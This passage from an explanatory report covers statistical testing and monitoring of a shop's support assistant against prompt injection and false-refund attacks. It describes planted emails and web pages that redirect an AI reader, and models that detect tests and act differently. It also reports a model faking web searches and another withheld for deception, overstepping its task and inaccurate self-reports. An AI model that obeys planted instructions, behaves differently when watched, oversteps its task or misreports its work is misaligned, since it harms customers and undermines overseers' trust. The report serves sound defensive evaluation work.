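| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

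The shop's list of forbidden outcomes covers leaked addresses but not disruption, the most common aim in the table. If the assistant reads a courier's web page that tells any AI reader to reply with random numbers, a customer might receive nonsense, even though the instruction's author had never heard of the shop. In trials with 13 models, up to 8 per cent of such instructions worked on smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the text kept the page's structure.

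The shop should keep testing for data theft despite the 13 in the last row. Khodayari and colleagues found that support agents were the main targets of those instructions, and a search of public pages can't show what people send to a private inbox. Both searches also looked for known phrases, so they would have missed attackers who chose their words more carefully. This may be one reason just 54 templates account for 95 per cent of what Khodayari and colleagues found.

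A long list of techniques can still miss what makes an attacker dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. But the most dangerous attackers differed from the rest by using AI agents to link techniques with little human involvement, and the catalogue has no entry for that. One attacker with the maximum risk score had used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk attackers. The shop's coverage table has the same limitation, because it counts each kind of attack separately.

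### Accurate filters and rare attacks

Even synthetic attacks identical to real ones would mislead if they made up too large a share of the test set. Suppose the shop's guardrail catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations. On the synthetic set, it flags 1,140 of the 1,200 attacks and 12 of the 1,200 harmless conversations. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are attacks, is 1,140 ÷ 1,152, or 99 per cent.

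On an ordinary day, the shop has 50 hostile conversations and 49,950 harmless ones. The guardrail catches about 48 of the hostile ones and wrongly flags about 500 of the harmless ones, so its precision is about 9 per cent. The guardrail is exactly as accurate as before, but harmless conversations now outnumber attacks by 999 to 1. If b is the base rate, and TPR and FPR are the guardrail's true-positive and false-positive rates, then

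precision = TPR·b ÷ (TPR·b + FPR·(1 − b)).

The table applies this formula to 50,000 conversations a day.

| Hostile share | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the synthetic set) | 23,750 | 250 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 4,750 | 450 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 475 | 495 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 (the shop's estimate) | 48 | 500 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 (planted emails alone) | 5 | 500 | 1% |

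At two minutes per alarm, staff would need about 18 hours a day to check them all. A precision of 9 per cent might be acceptable if an alarm only triggered another automatic check, but not if it blocked the customer.

For at least half of its alarms to be real, the guardrail could flag no more than about 1 in 1,050 harmless conversations. The synthetic set is too small to measure that rate, because at that rate the guardrail would wrongly flag only about one of the set's 1,200 harmless messages on average. Those messages are also near-copies of attacks, so they probably cause more false alarms than ordinary mail does. The shop's archive of customer emails is a better source. If the shop ran the guardrail on 50,000 of them, a rate of 1 in 1,050 would produce about 48 false alarms, enough for a reasonable estimate. Staff would have to read the flagged emails, since a few may be real attempts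 at fraud.

Google also found that most of the pages matching its list of phrases in a web search were harmless, and many were articles about prompt injection. It therefore had a language model sort the matches and people check the results. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 43 per cent of the 27,860 matches in the Common Crawl part of their search.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that a situation is artificial. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) collected records of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 working on traditional tests and in real conversations, then asked separate copies of the model which were which. The copies correctly labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the test records, depending on the type of test, and mistook 5.4 per cent of the real conversations for tests. The clues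 were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working, so Williams and colleagues also examined the model's reasoning. It explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples from tests for scheming or cheating, compared with 0.018 per cent of samples from real conversations.

If models behave better when they notice a test, the results will be too optimistic. OpenAI, in a March 2026 post on work with Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, says models' awareness of being tested has already affected some test results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model because it mentioned being in a test so often. Models can also behave worse when they think they are being tested, which makes results too pessimistic.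 Mythos 5 may have done so when it attacked real people after deciding that they were simulated. Recognising a test does not always change what a model does, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that recognition and behaviour can diverge substantially.

A model can notice an attack without realizing that it is being tested. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam sometimes remarked during jailbreak tests that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which may help it resist. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes clues in the task from clues in the surroundings. An email that asks for a refund to a stranger's account is suspicious, but a real attacker's email would be too. An order database with nine customers, all called "Test", is a clue that the assistant would never see in real use, so the shop's testers should remove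 it.

### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has tried reusing real conversations to avoid artificial clues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, deleted the last reply and had a new model write its own. They counted the harmful or dishonest replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. According to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of these reconstructed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

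The researchers tried the method on several GPT-5 models and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and later compared the forecasts with what happened. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the real rate of producing forbidden content had changed by at least that factor, the method correctly predicted the direction 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts.

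The method also seriously underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the previous model, partly because many of the rates hardly changed between the two models.

Attacks are rare in real conversations, so this method gives the shop little help with them. A sample of 10,000 conversations would include about 10 hostile ones and perhaps one planted email. The attacker's messages were also written in reply to the old model, so they cannot adapt to the new one. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that red teaming is still necessary for rare failures. A failure that occurs in 1 in 400,000 messages would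 happen at the shop about once a week, even if every conversation had only one reply.

The method is better suited to finding harm to ordinary customers. The shop can try it before launch by removing the staff's replies from old support emails and having the assistant write new ones. Orders may have changed since then, so the assistant needs a copy of the database from that time. Williams and colleagues faced a similar problem with coding agents, and had a language model imitate the tools. At first, when a second model compared simulated and real runs, it mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, when the imitating model could consult the original run, the code from that time and similar records.

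### Partial substitutes for attack traffic

Other collections come closer to real attacks, but each represents particular people.

| Source | Whom it represents | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Competitions | People attacking within the rules, for prizes or interest | Criminals weighing cost and the risk of detection |
| Bug bounties | Skilled people looking for serious faults | Crude attacks, and any idea of how common each kind is |
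| Collections of published jailbreaks | Researchers and others who share their methods | Attackers who keep their methods secret |
| Public chatbot conversations | Users who agreed to publication | People with something to hide |
| Planted instructions on the web | Website owners and people who post on their sites | Anyone who attacks by private email |
| Accounts banned by a developer | Attackers whom the developer caught | Attackers who escaped notice or used another service |

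Competition data is useful for its variety, but the mix of attacks depends on the rules. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) found that 51 per cent of the attack conversations in one contest used impersonation or fiction. Entrants had limited time and could not use automated search, so the figure doesn't measure how often criminals would choose those methods. Bug bounties can attract more experienced attackers, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used attacks from these programs that were developed against safeguards already in use.

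Published jailbreaks are easier to get. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) collects them from academic papers, practitioners' reports and public submissions, and its organisers do not invent new ones. A good score on it therefore shows resistance to known methods.

Public conversations are a better substitute for ordinary use than for real attacks. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. That accuracy is still useful to an outside researcher, but anyone planning a fraud had good reason to avoid a service that published transcripts.

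A shop that can afford only one of these sources should probably pay for a small bug bounty on the test copy of its assistant. The other collections contain attacks on other people's systems, and the shop couldn't use them to estimate how often to expect each kind of attack.

### The case for and against sharing real attacks

Kaur thinks building a collection of real attack traffic should take priority over enlarging existing benchmarks. Researchers could use it to test directly whether synthetic attacks resemble real ones. It would also help newcomers, since a shop about to launch an assistant has seen no attacks on it, while larger companies may have seen thousands on theirs. Anthropic gives a similar reason for publishing its misuse cases, which it hopes will help other developers recognise the same patterns.

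Privacy is one reason not to share real attack data. A planted email may contain the name and address of the customer whose refund the attacker wants. Estimating how often attacks occur also requires harmless conversations, which contain other people's personal details. OpenAI used conversations only from people who had allowed it to use their data to improve its models, and it published totals rather than the text of the conversations.

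Publishing a collection of attacks could also give attackers working methods and show them what defenders have noticed. Anthropic describes one criminal who appeared to collect bug-bounty submissions to learn about particular targets. A public collection also becomes less useful as a test once developers have trained their filters on it.

Companies can share some of this information without publishing the attacks. Guru and colleagues released figures on techniques and risk without identifying the attackers, which helps others decide what to test but gives them no examples to test with. Kaur suggests that independent bodies hold test collections and control who can use them. This seems the best compromise, because researchers could run real attacks against a system without letting everyone copy them. Somebody would still have to remove personal details and decide who gets access, and a small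 shop might not qualify. A shop without access could still describe new kinds of attack to its model supplier.

### When synthetic data is good enough

How closely synthetic attacks must resemble real ones depends on their purpose. Even an unrealistic email can expose a fault. To compare two versions of its assistant, the shop needs attacks varied enough that neither version can score better just by blocking a few phrases. Forecasting losses requires the closest resemblance, which the shop cannot verify before launch. The following checks can still reveal inadequate data.

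| Check | What the shop does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Mixes harmless synthetic messages with real emails and asks a person and a simple classifier to separate them | Either does much better than guessing |
| New source | Trains the filter without one writer's or model's examples, then tests it on those | The filter catches far fewer attacks |
| Format | Puts the same messages into forwarded chains and attachments | Verdicts change although the meaning has not |
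| Real harmless messages | Runs the filter on 50,000 old emails | More than about 50 false alarms |
| Recognition | Asks the model which of a mixed set of real and synthetic cases are tests | It picks out the synthetic ones |
| Fresh attackers | Gives people who have not seen the synthetic set a few days to attack | They succeed with methods missing from the coverage table |

The shop should choose the filter's cut-off, the score above which it flags a message, before running these checks. If testers pick a new cut-off for each set of messages, they use knowledge they won't have when real attacks arrive. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) therefore uses one cut-off throughout, set for a low false-alarm rate. It also describes an evaluation that removes duplicates across datasets, since a test is easier when it includes copies of training examples.

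Suppose the shop's filter catches 95 per cent of synthetic attacks like those it was trained on, 85 per cent of the split attacks that the shop held out of training, and 60 per cent of attacks by a freelance tester who had not seen any of the synthetic ones. The shop should use the 60 per cent figure when it sets its daily cap on refunds, because real attacks will also come from people whose attacks were not in the filter's training data.

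## What a clean test result supports at the release decision

Suppose the shop fixes every fault its testers have found, then runs a final test on the version it wants to release. The testers prepare 470 attempts to get false refunds and 50 planted emails, close to the mix the shop expects after launch. None of these 520 attacks succeeds.

All 520 attacks are new, because a clean result on the old ones might show only that the shop had fixed the particular faults those attacks exposed.

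### The highest success rate that fits a clean result

Assume for now that the attacks are independent and that each succeeds with probability p. As with repeated attempts at one goal, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 520 attacks the limit is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut that Kaur traces to a 1983 medical paper. The limit means that if the true success rate were above 0.57 per cent, more than 95 per cent of tests like this would have produced at least one successful attack. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance the assistant is safe.

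The shop expects 50 hostile conversations a day, or 18,250 a year. At 0.57 per cent, about 105 of them would succeed. The real number may be much lower, but the test can't rule out 105. This limit holds only if real attacks resemble the tested ones and the judge missed no successes.

The limit for planted emails alone is much weaker. With no successes in 50, it is 5.8 per cent, and the shop expects 1,825 planted emails a year, so up to about 106 could succeed. This equals the limit for all attacks together, because the results don't rule out every success being a planted email. The shop guessed earlier that each successful planted email would cost £1,000, against £40 for a false refund. Matching the test to the expected mix of attacks left the least evidence about the most serious risk. To lower the limit for planted emails to 10 successes a year, the shop would need to test about 550 of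 them with no successes.

### How many tests are enough

A test can also come out clean by luck. The table uses Kaur's figures for how often this happens and how many attacks would make it unlikely.

| True success rate | Chance that 520 attacks all fail | Attacks needed to bring that chance below 5% | Successes a year at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | About 183 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | About 18 |
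| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | About 2 |

The shop's test would almost certainly have exposed a success rate of 1 per cent, but it would probably have missed a rate of 0.1 per cent. Detecting a rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many attacks.

Comparing two versions takes more tests than setting a limit for one. Suppose attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time against the old assistant and 0.5 per cent against the new one. In 520 attacks on each, the shop should expect about five successes and about three, a difference that chance could easily produce or reverse. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts per model give only a 22.6 per cent chance of detecting the real difference, known as the test's power, and that 80 per cent power requires about 3,679 per model. For that figure, Kaur assumes the testers look only for an improvement and accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing one that isn't there.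 To detect a change for the worse as well, they need 4,670 per model.

If one of the 520 attacks had succeeded, the upper limit would have risen only to about 0.9 per cent. A single success can even be evidence for the lower of two rates. At a rate of 1 per cent, about five attacks would probably have succeeded, so one success fits a rate of 0.5 per cent better. But if the choice is between 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, one success is evidence for the higher rate. In both cases the shop has found a real fault and should repair it, whichever rate the success supports.

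### Attacks that resemble one another

The shop's 520 attacks come from 52 ideas, each in ten versions. If one version of a fake delivery complaint fails, the other nine will probably fail too, so they add less information than nine new ideas would.

Statisticians describe this resemblance with a correlation, ρ. At 0, the result of one attack reveals nothing about others in its family, and at 1 the whole family always succeeds or fails together. For families of m attacks, the number of tests shrinks by a factor called the design effect:

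design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 520 attacks carry about as much information as 274 independent ones (520 ÷ 1.9).

Putting 274 into the formula for the upper limit gives 1.1 per cent, but Kaur treats this as a rough guide. A more careful method, the beta-binomial model, allows the success rate to vary between families. For 52 families of ten with the same correlation, it gives an upper limit of about 0.8 per cent, or 150 successful attacks a year instead of 105.

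The shop can't estimate the correlation from a clean test, because every result is the same. It has to use an earlier test in which some attacks worked, such as the test of the assistant's first version, where planted emails led to 24 payments. If nearly all 24 came from three or four families, a correlation of 0.1 would be too low.

Collecting several responses to each prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model described 328 prompts, four of which drew a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts instead of responses. As Kaur points out, users receive responses, and nobody can work out the rate per response from the published figures.

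*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators state which quantity they are estimating and which assumptions connect it to the data. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain because the benchmark could have included other questions. According to NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

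Keller and colleagues tested their methods on results from 22 language models. One method, a generalised linear mixed model, estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. It separates variation between questions from variation in a model's answers to the same question. It often gives narrower margins of error, but it requires more assumptions. The shop can apply the same distinction without the full method. Running its 520 attacks a hundred times each would measure precisely how the assistant handles those attacks, but would add much less information about attacks outside that set.

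Results can also be correlated because the model recognises the test and behaves more carefully throughout. In that case, 520 clean results may provide little more evidence than one. More prompts of the same kind would not help, because the model would recognise those too.

### Positive controls and adaptive campaigns

A clean result is evidence that a fault is absent only if the test could have found it. Testers can check this with a positive control, a model or system known to have the fault. The shop has kept the first version of its assistant, which paid outsiders in response to 12 per cent of planted emails. If the 50 new emails are about as strong as the old ones, that version should make about six payments in response. If it makes none, the emails are probably too weak or the script that checks the accounts is broken, since at a 12 per cent rate only about one in 600 such tests would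 produce no payments.

A control matters even more for an adaptive campaign, in which a skilled tester changes each attack in response to the last result. A tester who sends 100 messages this way has carried out one trial, because each message depends on those before it. A second trial requires a different tester who starts over without seeing the first one's notes. Counting the 100 messages as independent trials would greatly overstate the evidence from a failed campaign.

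One failed campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of clean results on fixed prompts. Suppose testers find a way to steal a refund in 90 per cent of campaigns against an unsafe assistant, and in 10 per cent of campaigns against an acceptable one. A campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against the acceptable assistant as against the unsafe one. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence if attacks succeed on 0.1 per cent of prompts against the unsafe assistant and 0.05 per cent against the acceptable one.

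If the tester also breaks 85 per cent of acceptable assistants, a failed campaign is only weak evidence of which kind the shop has. Five failed campaigns would favour the acceptable assistant by only 7.6 to 1, less than the single campaign above. A test with a high attack success rate is informative only if that rate is much lower against safer systems.

Those 90 and 10 per cent figures are hypothetical, and real ones are hard to get. If ten testers attacked the shop's old assistant and nine succeeded, the true success rate could be from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. At 55 per cent, one failed campaign would favour the acceptable assistant by 2 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The success rate against acceptable systems is even harder to measure, because the shop would first need a system it knew to be acceptable. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive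 controls, but almost none publish how often their tests succeed against those models.

### How the cost of a mistake sets the evidence required

The shop needs more evidence if releasing an unsafe assistant would be expensive. Let L be the cost of that mistake divided by the cost of delaying a safe assistant. Kaur's rule is to release only when the odds that the assistant is unsafe are at most 1 to L.

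Suppose a wrong release would cost £100,000 and an unnecessary delay £10,000, so L is 10. The shop treats a success rate of 1 per cent as unsafe and 0.5 per cent as acceptable, and before testing it considers the two equally likely. It therefore needs a result that favours the acceptable rate by at least 10 to 1. If the attacks were independent, a clean result on 520 would be enough:

(0.995 ÷ 0.99)^520 = 13.7.

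But the attacks come in families of ten. If outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial model lowers the ratio from 13.7 to about 6, which is enough to reverse the decision. Many teams would never report such a correlation. The shop would need 66 clean families, or 660 attacks, to reach 10 to 1.

If a wrong release were 100 times as bad as a delay, the same rule would require 915 independent attacks. With the acceptable rate set at half the unsafe rate, it would require 9,204 attacks for an unsafe rate of 0.1 per cent and 92,097 for an unsafe rate of 0.01 per cent. If the shop initially thought the assistant was three times as likely to be unsafe as acceptable, the evidence would have to be three times as strong.

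The rule considers only two possible rates, and the real one could be neither. It also depends on guesses about costs and starting odds. Still, writing those guesses down before the test stops the shop from choosing a standard to fit its result.

### Learning about rarer failures

Testing with fixed prompts becomes impractical as failures get rarer. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one half the other, and finds that if the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000, a clean result on 100,000 independent prompts less than doubles the odds in favour of the lower one. This limit depends on what testers count as a failure, so one way round it is to count a more common event that comes before the rare one.

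The shop did this when it recorded how far each attack got. After its repairs, no planted email produced a payment, but the model tried to pay in 8 of 200 cases. From those near misses, the shop can estimate that the rate of attempted payments is roughly 2 to 8 per cent, which is much more informative than another count of zero payments. To estimate the rate of actual payments, the shop also needs to know how often the refund function fails to block an attempt, and whether the attacks that fool the model are also the ones most likely to get past the function.

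*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to attacks that appear to fail completely. A request that gets a harmful answer once in 100 attempts will usually look harmless in a test that sends it once. The researchers therefore measured the probability of a harmful answer to each request, instead of recording a single success or failure. They found that the highest probabilities in a set of requests rise predictably as the set grows. On a suitable scale, the rise is close to a straight line, so they fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to predict the highest values in a larger test.

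They tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the probability for the most dangerous of 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time. Across their tests of this kind, the method's forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average request instead of the worst ones.

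Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which someone with access to the model's internal probabilities can calculate with little computation. The shop would instead have to send each attack many times. In a smaller experiment that used repeated attempts, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

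Going from the shop's 520 attacks to a year's 18,250 is a 35-fold extrapolation, within the range the researchers tested. But the method needs some attacks that work occasionally. If all 520 fail a hundred times in a row, there is no trend to extrapolate. The method also assumes that future attacks come from the same source as the tested ones and that attackers do not adapt. It reduces the sample sizes needed above by replacing some of the testing with an assumption about how the worst cases grow. The shop could use the forecast to decide which attacks to investigate further, but shouldn't release the assistant based on it alone.

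### Tests that stopped a release

A bad result can settle a release decision with far fewer trials than a clean one. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back for directions (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It could also fail to accurately report what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, and the company had planned to release the model in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

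The shop would class both failures as acting beyond the task, a risk that involves no attacker. Thousands of clean jailbreak tests would not have revealed either one.

None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues surveyed in 2024 ended with a developer withholding its model, so the decision is notable. The strength of the evidence is harder to judge, because the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" doesn't specify the bar, which OpenAI set itself, or the measured rates. Another developer could not use the case to decide how much deception is too much.

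SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why testers should examine safeguards separately before a release decision. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model that OpenAI released on 17 November. In a test about evading biological screening, every version with the full production safeguards refused the requests. With the outer classifiers turned off, however, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

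If SecureBio had tested only the complete product, it would have had a clean result and no sign that one layer was providing nearly all the protection. It also tested a version without biological safeguards at either level. A version like that can serve as a positive control, because it shows whether the requests would get harmful help without those safeguards.

### A short reporting form

Developers publish too little for readers to make most of the calculations above. In a preliminary review of nine reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the reports described how strongly the results were correlated. Kaur proposes a form with 22 entries for each kind of harm, though a shorter one would cover the shop's decision.

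| Entry | What the shop writes |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Release candidate, with all tools and filters on |
| Threat models | False refunds and planted instructions |
| What counts as one trial | One attack, run from start to finish in a new case |
| Result | 0 of 470 false refunds; 0 of 50 planted emails |
| Families | 52 families of ten, with an assumed correlation of 0.1 |
| Upper limit, all attacks | 0.57% if independent; about 0.8% allowing for families |
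| Upper limit, planted emails | 5.8% if independent; about 8% allowing for families |
| Near misses | The model tried to pay an outsider in 2 of 50 cases, and the refund function blocked both |
| Positive control | The same 50 emails produced 5 payments in the first version |
| Adaptive campaigns | Two testers, three days each, no payments |
| Evidence required | 10 to 1 in favour of 0.5% over 1%, set before the test |
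| Evidence obtained | About 6 to 1 from the 520 attacks |
| Untested | Attacks that work through saved notes |
| Main assumption | Real attacks resemble the tested ones |

Going by this form, the shop has not met its own standard for a full release. It can delay the launch while the testers write at least 14 more families of attacks, and it should add several hundred planted emails. Larger developers also delay work. For example, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and it held back some larger training runs for longer while it set stricter requirements.

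More prompts may be the wrong way to close some gaps. For attacks through saved notes, the shop could remove the notes or ask an engineer to prove that an outsider's text can never reach one. As part of its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated internal coding work to look for rare misbehaviour that occurs without an attacker. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November, OpenAI began letting outside groups, including Apollo Research and METR, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. A small shop can't arrange that, but it can ask its model supplier for results from such assessments.

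The shop can also restrict the release, which reduces the damage even if the success rate stays the same. It could launch without saved notes, allow refunds only to the original card, and give the assistant only a tenth of conversations for the first month. At that share, the assistant would receive about 150 hostile conversations in the month. At the upper limit of 0.8 per cent, about one would succeed, and the daily cap on refunds would limit the loss.

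## What to monitor and retest after release

Suppose the extra tests go well, and after a month on a tenth of its traffic, the shop gives the assistant all 50,000 conversations a day. Before launch, the shop could calculate an attack success rate because the testers wrote every attack and knew how many had succeeded. Now strangers write the attacks, and the shop sees only those its guardrail flags and the losses somebody notices. It can no longer calculate the rate because it doesn't know how many attacks it has missed.

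After release, the shop starts to learn what real attackers want, which it could only guess before. It expected about 15 planted emails in the first month (a tenth of 5 a day, for 30 days). If staff find 40, that estimate was far too low, and the true number is probably even higher because they won't have found them all.

Some faults will also have survived testing. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) cites repeated VentureBeat surveys of companies that test their AI before release. Roughly 42 to 52 per cent of these companies had released an AI agent or feature within the past year that passed its tests and later failed in use. These percentages are shares of companies, so a company with one failure among fifty features counts the same as one with ten failures.

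### Six kinds of monitoring

The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, AI 800-4) divides monitoring into six kinds. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops that CAISI held in 2025 with people from companies, universities and federal agencies. The last column of the table applies the six kinds to the shop.

| Kind | Question | What the shop could check |
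|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Whether the assistant still finds the right order |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Whether the refund function and the logs are running |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether customers understand the replies |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Whether anyone is planting instructions or obtaining false refunds |
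| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant laws and rules? | Whether the assistant respects customers' legal right to a refund |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system benefit people more widely? | Whether some groups of customers fare worse than others |

A security team that watched only for attacks would miss two of the shop's four original risks, because those two involve no attacker. Security monitoring also depends on operational monitoring. If the email system and the refund function keep separate logs with no shared case number, an investigator may not be able to match a payment to the email that caused it.

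Rao and colleagues list deception as the only obstacle specific to security. A model may behave well when it detects that it is being monitored. Many of the obstacles they found apply to every kind of monitoring. Workshop participants complained that nobody had agreed what to measure, and one was unsure where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to a conventional security flaw. Companies have little incentive to publish their incidents, so each has to discover for itself what others already know. Some organisations also lack the expertise to recognise an attack on an AI system.

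Privacy limits how closely a company can monitor a system after release. To find attacks, the shop's staff have to read customers' emails, some of which describe illnesses or money troubles. The shop could hide names and addresses from staff, but other details in an email may still identify the customer.

Rao and colleagues collected both opinions and published findings but did not test any monitoring methods. A team can use their six categories to look for gaps in its plan, but it needs other evidence on which methods work.

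### What each signal misses

The shop can learn about attacks from several sources.

| Signal | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations | Attacks that resemble ones the guardrail knows | Everything the guardrail gets wrong, which includes the most successful attacks |
| Random audits | An unbiased sample of all traffic | Rare attacks, unless the sample is enormous |
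| Customers' reports | Harm that a customer notices and blames on the shop | Leaks that nobody notices, and errors in the customer's favour |
| Records of payments and address changes | What the assistant actually did | Harmful replies, which leave no trace in the accounts |
| Bug bounties | Serious faults that skilled people find | How often criminals use those faults |
| Threat intelligence | Attacks on other organisations | Attacks aimed at the shop alone |

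Flagged conversations are the easiest to collect, but at the shop's base rate only about 9 per cent of them are real attacks. They are still worth reading because a person who sends five blocked messages may have sent a sixth that the guardrail let through, so staff should also read the other messages from that account.

Customers' reports depend on who bothers to complain. One workshop participant said people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Others may not know they can report a problem, or may find the form too long. A customer who receives £40 from the shop by mistake has no reason to report it.

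A bug bounty report may also come from someone who has already exploited the fault. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. Before paying for a report, the shop should search its logs for earlier uses of the same method.

### The blind spot in a random audit

Assume that the guardrail does as well against real attacks as it did against synthetic ones, and catches 95 per cent of them. Of the 50 hostile conversations a day, it misses 2.5 on average. It also flags about 500 harmless ones, so about 49,450 conversations remain unflagged, with the 2.5 missed attacks somewhere among them. If staff read 1,000 of these at random, the average number of attacks they read is

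1,000 × 2.5 ÷ 49,450 = 0.05.

The chance that the audit contains even one missed attack is about 5 per cent. At two minutes per conversation, the audit takes 33 hours. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, staff would have to read about 59,000 conversations, which would take nearly 2,000 hours.

An audit that finds no attacks in 1,000 conversations also rules out very little. By the formula for a clean test, the 95 per cent upper limit is 0.3 per cent, or about 148 missed attacks a day, which is about three times the total number the shop thinks it receives.

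The shop learns more when an audit finds a missed attack. The freelance tester got past the guardrail in 40 per cent of attempts. If real attackers succeed as often, the guardrail misses 20 attacks a day, and an audit of 1,000 conversations has about a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one of them. The first audit is therefore nearly seven times as likely to contain a missed attack if the guardrail catches 60 per cent of attacks as if it catches 95 per cent.

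These calculations assume that staff recognise every attack they read. The shop can check this by slipping 20 known attacks into the sample. If staff notice only 12 of them, the chance that an audit finds an attack falls from 5 to 3 per cent.

The shop can do better by concentrating on conversations in which the assistant did something an attacker would want. Suppose 1,500 unflagged conversations a day end in a refund or a new delivery address, and on one day two of them are missed attacks. A random sample of 1,000 of these conversations would have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of the attacks. This sample would miss an attack that persuaded the assistant to disclose an address in a reply, so staff should still read a few hundred conversations chosen at random from the rest.

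### Sangfor's self-updating guardrail

Once the shop has found a missed attack, it needs to update its guardrail before many others try the same attack. Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has automated most of this work for its own guardrail product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has been the main way of updating the product since April 2026.

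The guardrail is a small language model that labels each conversation harmful or harmless. It tends to miss two kinds of new threats. The first is a familiar request in an unfamiliar form, such as one an attacker has rewritten in classical Chinese. The second is a harm that is new to the guardrail but ordinary in its wording, such as advice that encourages gambling.

Sangfor's staff collect new disguises from customer feedback, their own red-team exercises, research papers and security forums. They also use an automatic detector to find new harms. It converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the average distance to the ten most similar examples in the training data. It keeps a conversation if this distance is greater than for 99 per cent of the training examples. It groups similar conversations and alerts staff when a group reaches 30 conversations.

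A person decides whether the group represents a new harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise. Ming and colleagues require this confirmation because an attacker could otherwise feed the system misleading examples and corrupt its training. They also say that new harms are found mainly through customers, so the detector supplements people's reports.

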